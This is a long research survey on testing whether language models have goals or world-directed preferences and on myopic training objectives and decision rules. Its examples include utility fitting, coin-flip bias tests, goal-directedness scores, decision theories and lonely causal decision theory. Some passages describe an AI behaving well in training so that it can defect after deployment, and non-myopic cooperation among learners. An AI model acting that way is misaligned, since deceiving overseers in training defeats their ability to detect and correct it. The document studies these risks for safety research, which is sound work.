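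|---|---|---|
| Text predictor, which copies the human rates | 0.19 | 0 |
| Broken printer, which always writes "hold" | 0.69 | 0 |
| Forecaster, which writes the word more likely to come true | 0.69 | 0 |
| Rescuer, which writes the word that saves more banks | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the depositors change so that the word "fail" saves banks, the predictor still writes it after 80% of bad rumours. A preference for failure after bad rumours therefore predicts half of the predictor's behaviour well and the other half equally badly, so the best β is zero. The rescuer changes its word when the depositors change, and its score stays the same.

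This works only if the utility function is not allowed to refer to the type of depositor. Otherwise, a utility function that favors survival with the original depositors and failure with the new ones would fit the printer perfectly. A rescuer that could not learn about the change would also score zero.

### What past behaviour implies about new conditions

Testing a system under changed conditions is not always possible, so it would be useful to predict the result from earlier behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such predictions are limited even under favourable assumptions. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever has the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for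 the effects of every decision in the original environment, and that the observer knows those probabilities and the utility function.

In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments to improve patients' health, and blood pressure also affects the result. Two causal models agree on every probability in the original data. If all patients then take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time in the first model, compared with 40% and 80% in the second. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned and so can't predict its choice.

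Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Suppose the new condition fixes a variable Z at the value z, the utility Y is 0 or 1, and the system observes nothing else before it chooses. Their first theorem then says that the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

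P(z and Y = 1, given d) + P(z and Y = 0, given d*) > 1.

For the two treatments, the sum is 0.6 one way round and 0.2 the other, so the observer can rule out neither.

In the bank example, suppose a system is known to want the bank to survive and has tried both words in the past. The bank's website worked on a share g of past days, and on those days the bank survived 70% of the time after "hold" and 20% after "fail". The bank now makes sure that the website always works. An observer can rule out "fail" only if 0.7g + 0.8g > 1, so g must be above two thirds. If the website worked less often, the system might believe that some hidden cause of the breakdowns would have reversed the effect of the bulletins.

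Observations from several environments narrow the possibilities. But if the system knows only that some part of the world has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out none of them. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour cannot establish whether a system regards its decisions as fair, if fairness means that a person would have fared just as well had they belonged to another group. An observer can, however, use behaviour to set bounds on how much harm the system believes it causes.

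The most important assumption for hidden preferences is that the observer knows the utility. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the medical AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the biomarker in the data. The preference gap is the difference in expected utility between two treatments according to the AI, and it can range from −1 to 1. When the observer knew the utility, the gap in favour of treatment 1 was at least −0.4. If the AI's idea of health includes at least 90% of the cases that the biomarker counts as healthy, this lower bound falls to −0.64. If nothing connects the two, the bound is −1, which gives no information because the gap can never be lower than that.

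Low log loss on the archive is like a good biomarker reading. The network that writes "hold" only for real depositors has a perfect record on archive text, but we can use that record to predict its later bulletins only if we already know how its training loss relates to whatever it pursues.

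## Goal-directedness tests run on language models

MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG only in small simulated worlds, but other researchers have tested large language models. Some give a model a goal and measure how fully it uses its abilities to reach that goal. Others ask a model to choose between states of the world and look for a pattern in its choices.

Whether the results apply to a text predictor depends on how developers trained the tested model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, calls any model with post-training an "instruct" model. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, and preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies marked preferred and rejected. Nearly all the evidence below comes from instruct models.

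### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R_c is the best average score that a system with the same abilities could get. A value of 1 means the model fully uses those abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

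Suppose a prompt asks a model to keep a bank open. Choosing words at random keeps the bank open 45% of the time, and always writing "hold" keeps it open 70% of the time. A model that writes "hold" 80% of the time keeps it open 60% of the time. If the model always identifies the safer word when asked only which word is safer, its goal-directedness (GD) is (0.60 − 0.45)/(0.70 − 0.45) = 0.6. If it identifies the safer word only 80% of the time, its GD is 1, because 60% is the best it can do with that ability.

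The experiments used simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring their heights with a noisy instrument. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In two others, it had to carry out its plan despite random errors and distractions, and one of these also hid the heights. To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each step separately, for example by asking for the height of a single block. They then simulated how well a system with those error rates would do on the whole task.

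A spring 2025 study tested eight chat models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer models. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, then started building after measuring each block only once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

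Longer conversations did not fully explain the shortfall, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The method assumes that models use their full abilities on the separate steps, so a model that held back equally on the steps and the full task would look less able but still get a high score.

Everitt and colleagues state that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score may mean that a habit from fine-tuning, such as keeping answers short, competes with that goal. A high score shows that the model follows instructions well. The same model might score 1 both when told to save a bank and when told to ruin it, so the score does not show which outcome the model would favour without instructions.

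### Comparing actions with decoded beliefs

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* accounts for ability differently, by checking whether a model's mistakes make sense given what it appears to believe. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before acting. The model is given a whole grid as text and has to reach a goal square one move at a time.

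The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model also moved towards keys that served no purpose. With the door removed, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This tendency did not come from the goal in the prompt, but a text predictor could learn such an association from stories and game transcripts without preferring anything.

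The researchers trained probes to decode the model's beliefs. Probes are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal for the decoded grid. 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one, which suggests that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in open areas. About 87% of moves were optimal for the real grid, slightly more than for the decoded one, so the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

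Other probes could partly predict the next few moves. But when the researchers altered activations to test for a causal role, they changed the model's actions only by intervening at every layer at once. So the model doesn't necessarily use information at the point where a probe can read it.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The block and grid tests supply a goal, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for preferences that the prompt does not supply in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders.

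They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If "the bank survives" had an average utility of 1, "the bank fails" had 0, and each had a variance of one half, the model would choose survival 84% of the time.

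Such utilities fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

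Mazeika and colleagues' method does not measure ability separately. A model that didn't understand the outcomes might choose erratically or answer "A" every time, and the fit would show incoherence or indifference. Growing coherence could therefore partly reflect better reading comprehension. The researchers interpret a constant "A" as indifference, and they average over both orders of the options, which turns it into an even split. This averaging improved predictions of other choices, but it would also produce an even split if the model answered "A" every time out of confusion.

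One of their own experiments also complicates the conclusion. They told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The correlation between utilities was 0.98 for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One line of text could replace one set of utilities with another, so a good fit does not show that the network has a standing preference of its own.

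### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues report in *Utility Engineering* that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels and small changes of wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, dispute the broader conclusion, reporting that the main findings they tried to reproduce from *Utility Engineering* disappeared when they let a model say it was indifferent. When they changed only the format of survey questions about values, for example by reversing the answer scale, the answers of five leading models often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) likewise finds that using several phrasings of moral choices reveals inconsistencies that don't show up with a single phrasing.

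These results can be reconciled, because a list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid impact could keep nearly the same overall ranking even if many choices between closely ranked options flipped. Forcing a model to choose can also make a negligible difference look like a preference.

Rewording doesn't explain all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines choices by the chat model gpt-oss-20b about whom to sacrifice in an accident. The model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Such cycles remained common even with the prompt and the order of options held fixed, and there were more of them than random noise around a single ranking would produce.

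*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether models' preferences extend to slightly different outcomes. If a model prefers rescuing a bank to building a park, it should also prefer a rescue that protects more depositors. Choosing the park over that better rescue would be a reversal. The researchers made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. Only 59.5% of the sequences were free of reversals. The models picked the better of two versions 97% of the time when they saw both together, so lack of comprehension can't explain the reversals. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and GPT-5.4 had more reversals than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

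In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, for example. These preferences concern the model's own activity, so they are weak evidence about whether it favours some states of the outside world.

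### Do the preferences guide other behaviour?

A world-directed preference should affect outputs that can bring about the preferred outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven instruct models and used them to correctly predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if its entry won. Language-model judges compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

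Entries written for a high-utility outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since entries written under an explicit instruction to make an effort won 76.8%. The promised outcomes also affected the quality of the entries in some cases. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of comparisons with one that had no sponsor.

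This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general motive, though it doesn't rule out an effect on more direct choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, and finds that these inferred preferences describe the models' later actions much better than stated preferences do. In the bank example, the relevant evidence would therefore be whether the model chooses "fail" or "hold" when the word has consequences, rather than its answer about whether banks should survive.

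### A proposal to measure agency from activations

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and patterns of decision across tasks.
- **Independent operation** is how far it can proceed without asking a human for guidance.
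- **Goal persistence** is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

They would train a probe on scenarios for each dimension to estimate that dimension's current level from the activations. A second probe would supply a direction to add to the activations, and a controller would adjust the amount added until the estimate matched a chosen setting. They call these controls "agency sliders" and suggest that regulators could use them to set limits.

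Boddy and Joseph present no experiments. The failed single-layer interventions in the grid study suggest that reading a property may be easier than controlling it. The dimensions also need testing under changed conditions, because the broken printer follows the same pattern every day and never asks for help, so it could look rigid and independent without preferring anything.

### Base models compared with fine-tuned versions

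| Test | Models | Check on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Eight chat models | Separate tests of each step |
| Grid study | One chat model | Comparison with decoded beliefs |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Chat models in most experiments | None |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 15 post-trained configurations, one base model | Direct comparison of versions |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Seven instruct models | Instructions to make an effort |

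The "base" models in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) are instruct models that have not had the study's own extra training. Between a quarter and a half of these models' direct decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Adding payoffs to a question also changed the stated probabilities, which should not happen in a disinterested predictor. But since the models already had post-training, these results don't show how a pure text predictor would behave.

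Ajayi and colleagues did include a true base model, GLM-4.5 Base. Only 10.1% of its sequences were free of reversals, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers read the base model's probabilities directly, so even a tiny dip counted as a reversal. The post-trained models mostly gave firm answers, and a sequence with the same answer throughout passes the test. A statistical test detected an overall trend in 87.4% of the base model's sequences and 79.1% of the post-trained model's. The base model's answers therefore favoured better outcomes, as they would if it faithfully copied human answers.

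Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, makes a cleaner comparison with a test that other researchers designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Nothing in the text favours heads or tails, so an accurate predictor gives each a probability of one half. The test covers 100 pairs of tasks and swaps both the order of the tasks and which task heads stands for, which cancels any bias toward a particular word or position.

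Nguyen ran the test on 13 pairs of base and instruct models. The base models' probabilities stayed close to one half, with a mild bias only in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Many of the instruct models favoured the result that led to the harmless task, and the bias generally grew with model size. Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct gave that result a probability of about 83%.

OLMo's developers released versions from each stage of training, so Nguyen could identify the stage at which the bias appeared. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies. It appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. DPO alone is not enough to produce the bias, because a parallel version, OLMo 3 32B Think, also went through DPO but showed little bias at any stage.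 Think's preference data ranked the quality of reasoning, whereas Instruct's ranked chat replies.

Further training can also reverse this preference. After fine-tuning on dangerous advice about extreme sports, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the harmless result of a coin flip a probability of about 43%, although the training data contained only ordinary user requests, none involving coin flips. The results don't show whether the preference belongs to the assistant character or to the network as a whole.

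Post-training also changed apparent preferences in other comparisons, but not always in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) finds that post-training made Llama and Qwen models more likely to put personal preferences above cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral models less likely. *The Value Axis* (2026) studies an internal signal that tracks whether a model is on course to succeed. In a chat model, the signal was highest for prompts with a clear role and a strict output format. The base model did not show this pattern.

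Some parts of the assistant character exist before post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes an internal direction associated with that character in two instruct models and adds it to the activations of their base versions. The base models then tend to continue text in the voice of helpful human characters. A base model can thus represent helpful people without favouring harmless outcomes in the coin test.

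### A decisive test on a base predictor

The coin test is a good starting point because the correct probability is known and the prompt gives the model no goal. The text could say that a lender will rescue the bank if a coin lands heads and let it fail if the coin lands tails. A second version would swap the two results.

A probability of one half in both versions would be weak evidence of indifference if the model had not understood the text. The test therefore needs a version in which the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and another in which the model is told how the coin landed and asked what happened to the bank.

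| Text | Indifferent predictor, P(heads) | Predictor biased towards survival, P(heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, heads saves the bank | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Fair coin, tails saves the bank | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Weighted coin, heads saves the bank | 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Weighted coin, tails saves the bank | 0.8 | Below 0.8 |

Prompts for base models have to be plain text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small Qwen base model produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, and suggests using a few worked examples in a format that matches the instruct model's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) averages its base-model results over several prompts and both orders of the options, because a single prompt can strongly bias answers toward the option in one position.

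The coin test would detect a biased forecast, but a system could forecast coins accurately and still choose words that save banks. In a second part, the experimenters should therefore request a bulletin under each of the four accounts of depositors that distinguish a copier, a forecaster and a rescuer. Before counting any answer, they should check that the model can predict the bank's fate after each word. They should also vary the supposed writer, from an official who wants to save the bank to a speculator who wants it to fail. If the bias reverses with the writer, the text explains it. A bias towards survival under every writer would be better evidence of a preference in the network, if it exceeded the bias in the training text.

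That last condition is hard to check with an ordinary base model, because nobody knows exactly how often comparable passages in its corpus favour survival. Researchers could instead train a smaller model from scratch on an archive with known rates. They would then know the correct probabilities in advance, such as 0.8 and 0.2 in the bank archive, and any consistent departure from them would need another explanation.

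The experiment also needs a positive control, a copy of the model that the researchers train to favour survival. If the test missed a bias of, say, five percentage points in that copy, a null result for the original would be little evidence that it has no such bias. With 400 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 0.1 across their results, the average would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. Prompts that reuse the same few descriptions provide less information, so Nguyen adjusts the margins for repeated tasks.

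Finally, the researchers could post-train copies of the same base model and repeat the test after every stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and the reverse. It mostly uses balanced data in the earlier stages, so the model has no strong preference when the final stage begins. The same design would show which kind of training, if any, gave the bank predictor a preference it lacked before.

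## Myopia in the training objective and in the decision rule

A predictor that passed the coin test could still have an aim, such as keeping its own loss low. It might be safe if it pursued that aim only through the word it is currently writing. AI safety researchers call a model myopic if it disregards effects beyond the current step or episode. They mainly hope that myopia would rule out deception. A model that behaved well in training so that it could act on other aims after release would be giving up something now for something later, which a myopic model would not do.

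*Myopia Mythology* describes myopia as a cluster of ideas rather than one well-defined concept. An objective is myopic if it scores only near effects. A decision rule is myopic if it leaves out some effects of a choice, whatever the objective is. A network's internal computation can also be myopic, which is a separate question.

### Myopic objectives

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

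r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the present reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts, so the objective is per-step myopic. A per-episode myopic objective counts all the rewards in the current episode, which is a run of steps that ends with a reset, and none after it.

Suppose the bank predictor writes a bulletin every morning and each week is an episode. Under a per-step objective, only today's score matters. Under a per-episode objective, the predictor could accept a worse score on Monday to get a better one on Friday, but not to get a better one the following week.

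Both definitions limit the objective's time horizon but not its subject. A system that receives a reward of 1 each evening if the bank survived that day has a per-step myopic objective, yet it also has a control incentive on the bank. Myopia rules out only plans whose reward comes later, so a myopic system can still have world-directed preferences.

### The button game

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests these ideas with a button. Pressing it gives the agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it gives 0. An agent that values only its present reward should press, because pressing adds 1 whatever happened in the previous episode. An agent that doesn't press gives up reward in this episode to do better in a later one, which is the kind of trade that deception requires.

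Yet an agent with a fully myopic objective may refrain from pressing. Suppose it knows that its predecessor faced the same choice and reasoned in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, so its own reward is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained, and its reward is 0. This is superrational reasoning, in which an agent assumes that similar reasoners will choose as it does. The agent compares only rewards in its own episode, but refraining also benefits its successor. The two agents need not reason very similarly, because refraining has the higher expected reward whenever the predecessor is more than 10 percentage points more likely to have pressed if the agent presses than if the agent refrains.

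Uncertainty about the current step can have the same effect. In a second version, a press takes 10 from every step after the 1,000th, including the current step if the agent is already past that point. If the agent assigns probability q to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q, so it refrains when q exceeds 0.1. If it considers itself equally likely to be at any of 1,200 steps, q is about 0.17 and it refrains, but with 1,050 steps, q is about 0.05 and it presses. Similarly, an AI that cannot tell training from deployment might behave well in both because it could gain from doing so in one of them.

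In a third version, pressing a STOP button gives the present agent +1, and pressing a DEFERENCE button gives it −1 but gives the previous episode's agent +10. The present agent has a reason to press DEFERENCE if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it will exist.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" that refuses all such deals, never doubts which step it is in, and never rewrites itself into something cleverer. It concedes that even this would not guarantee safety. An agent whose only goal is not to press the button is perfectly myopic and never presses it. The triviality problem recurs here, because any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function.

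### What an agent treats itself as choosing

Whether the agent refrains depends on what it takes its choice to affect. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express this with the mechanism variables used in agent discovery. Let D be the decision on one occasion and D̃ the mechanism variable behind it, which is the agent's policy. Three well-known decision theories then calculate expected utility differently:

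- **Evidential decision theory** conditions on the decision: E[U | D = d, observations].
- **Causal decision theory** intervenes on the decision: E[U | do(D = d), observations].
- **Functional decision theory** intervenes on the policy and ignores observations: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. It also treats the policy of any system running the same code as an effect of this intervention.

The standard test is Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would take the closed box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, so that choice has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both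 always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone.

In a second version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. In a third problem, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical code. Defecting is better for the agent whatever the opponent does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

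| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Causal, but choosing a policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A language model uses the same stored weights at every step, so a graph of the button game can have one mechanism variable for all the steps. An agent that follows causal decision theory changes only its present choice, holds its predecessor's choice fixed, and presses the button, while an agent that chooses the policy changes both choices together and doesn't press it.

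The control incentives in earlier sections start from the decision node. MacDermott and colleagues point out that previous incentive analysis assumed causal decision theory, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. Suppose an exact copy of the bank predictor wrote the whole archive. A causal reasoner treats that text as fixed, so its best forecast matches the copy's rates, with a loss of 0.72 bits. A functional reasoner treats the copy's words as depending on the policy it is choosing. If it chose to always write "fail", it would expect the copy to have always written "fail" too, giving a loss of zero.

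Ordinary gradient descent holds the archive fixed, so it doesn't push a network towards this policy. Functional decision theory also has an unsolved problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find out by experiment what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere. They suggest that an evidential theory that conditions on the policy is probably an adequate substitute when analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems.

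### Lonely causal decision theory

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), a rule under which an agent treats its choice as having no effect on other agents' decisions or its own later ones.

To see how it works, suppose the bulletin writer earns 1 for matching the human's word and 2 if the bank survives. The bank's fate depends on the depositors' decision:

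Bulletin → Depositors → Bank → Reward

After a bad rumour, an ordinary causal agent expects 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 from "fail" and 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.6 from "hold". It writes "hold" to save the bank. An LCDT agent goes through four steps:

1. It marks every node in its causal model that is a decision by an agent. Here these include the bulletin and the depositors' choice.
2. On every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, it cuts the last arrow. Here that is the arrow from Bulletin to Depositors.
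3. It fills the gap with a fixed prior over its own choice. If the prior is even, the depositors act as if each word were equally likely, and the bank survives with probability (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 whichever word the agent writes.
4. It picks the best action in this edited model and performs it in the real world. "Fail" is now worth 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and "hold" 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so it writes "fail".

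The agent still wants the bank to survive, but it no longer counts its influence on the depositors. The prior doesn't affect the choice here because it adds the same amount to both options.

The rule aims to expose deception during training. In a problem from the same post, an agent goes through training steps and then deployment steps but can't tell them apart. Defecting earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment, and ends the game. With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p has an expected payoff of p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. The post's figure of one third comes from a classic puzzle with different payoffs. The agent therefore sometimes cooperates in training so that it can defect later. In training, the result of an action depends on an overseer. An LCDT agent assumes its action can't influence the overseer, so it is indifferent between the training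 outcomes. Only the deployment payoff affects its choice, so it always defects, and the developers catch it at the first step.

LCDT does not limit how far ahead an agent looks. If the agent in the first button game used LCDT and also valued the next episode's reward, it would count the −10, because no decision lies between the button and the penalty. An LCDT agent might also start building a factory, expecting to finish it later.

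### Objections to LCDT

LCDT needs a way to tell agents from non-agents before it can decide which arrows to cut. If trading programs withdraw the deposits and the model treats the programs as machinery, there is no arrow to cut, and the LCDT agent writes "hold" again. The same happens if the model represents each depositor in so much mechanical detail that no single part counts as an agent. The post expresses the hope that a learned world model will contain a natural concept of an agent, or that imitating how people apply the concept will make the LCDT agent label things cautiously. Agent discovery could supply the labels in principle, but its results depend on which variables the model includes.

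An LCDT agent also plans with a deliberately false model. In an example from the comments, an agent considering whether to burn a kite that someone is flying must assume that this won't change the person's decision. It can therefore be 99% certain that the kite is gone and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. The commenter argued that almost any action changes what other agents can do, so a consistent LCDT agent would have to believe that it affects nothing. One reply accepted the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent decides, while the agent learns from an accurate model. Another commenter added that a causal model with cut links always gives an answer, though it may be a poor one. For example, the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same regardless.

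The rule also makes an agent less capable. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, or to prefer one answer to another if a person provides its reward. The post therefore recommends LCDT mainly for imitating people or simulating other systems, where the agent has nobody to influence.

LCDT works much like the other devices for removing incentives. A commenter observes that cutting the arrow removes a control incentive on other agents' decisions. LCDT breaks the last link in the chain from an answer to people's reactions, while counterfactual oracles break the first.

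### A myopic learner inside an outer training loop

These arguments concern idealised reasoners, but in 2020 Krueger and colleagues showed that very simple learners with a myopic objective can also end up acting for the benefit of later steps. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it will later receive. In their game, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

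| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A learner with a discount factor of zero should therefore defect, even though always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −½. Learners trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, defected almost every time.

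The researchers then added population-based training, the outer loop that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward and the discount factor did not change.

A longer time horizon in the outer loop explains part of this. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it evaluated learners on a single step. The paper explains this with an example of five cooperators, each earning 0. One switches to defecting, earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original earns −½ because of its own earlier defection. The copy then overwrites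 the original, so there are still only two defectors. After that, both earn −½, and replacement favours the cooperators.

Cooperation could also appear without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. A run of defections mostly earns −½, because each defection follows another, which lowers the estimate for defecting until the learner goes back to cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, learners with a discount factor of zero cooperated most of the time, but only from a specially chosen starting point. Without it, they always learned to defect. The cause is the same correlation that superrational reasoning relies on, but here it works through averages of past rewards rather than through reasoning about other agents.

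Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's cooperation benefits another. This brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only above 60% accuracy.

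These are toy systems, and the policy in the game has a single adjustable number. They show that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but they are poor evidence about how often large models would behave non-myopically. A later comment under *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes current policy-gradient training, which rewards individual actions and so should teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such games, from selection among whole policies, which could favour collusion. Under the proposal to run the game on language models, a model that still cooperated after fine-tuning on the present reward alone would be a serious warning sign, though a capable model might recognise the published test.

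### Steering tests on language models

For a language model, the corresponding behaviour is steering: choosing a word because of the words that will follow it. *Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022) calls a model myopic if it generates each token only to minimise loss on that token. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token to reduce the total loss over several tokens.

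In one experiment, models were asked to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B. One was offensive and false, and the other was a harmless greeting. The letters are neutral, so choosing one more often would show that the text of the answers influenced the choice. Over 1,088 prompts, the base GPT-3 models showed almost no bias on average, but three of the four fine-tuned InstructGPT models favoured the letter of the harmless answer. With 1,122 control prompts, in which both answers were harmless or both offensive, the bias was close to zero. The prompts combined about 25 templates with about 32 pairs of answers, so the results are less certain than the number of prompts suggests.

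Murphy and Kinniment first took the bias as a sign of non-myopia and later withdrew that conclusion. A myopic model could also avoid the letter A because A stands next to offensive text in the prompt. They planned a second experiment to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would ask only for a letter, while others would lead the model to repeat the whole answer. They would count the model's behavior as non-myopic if it avoided the offensive option more strongly when it would have to repeat it.

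### Steering or correct prediction

A commenter on the experiment questioned whether even that result would show non-myopia. If a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor will avoid the letter A, because such an assistant would rarely choose it. A second model trained to imitate the first would do the same without the prompt, and so might a third trained by reinforcement learning to avoid offensive replies. The commenter argued that because all three behave alike, either all are myopic or none is. Murphy replied that the bias would suggest non-myopia only if the model had been trained on whole replies and the prompt did not ask for inoffensive text. On that view, judging whether a model is myopic requires knowing how it was trained as well as how it behaves.

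The mathematics of log loss supports the commenter. The probability of a word already includes everything that may follow it, since it is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with that word. The log loss of a whole text is also the sum of the losses on its tokens:

−log q(x₁, …, xₙ) = −Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

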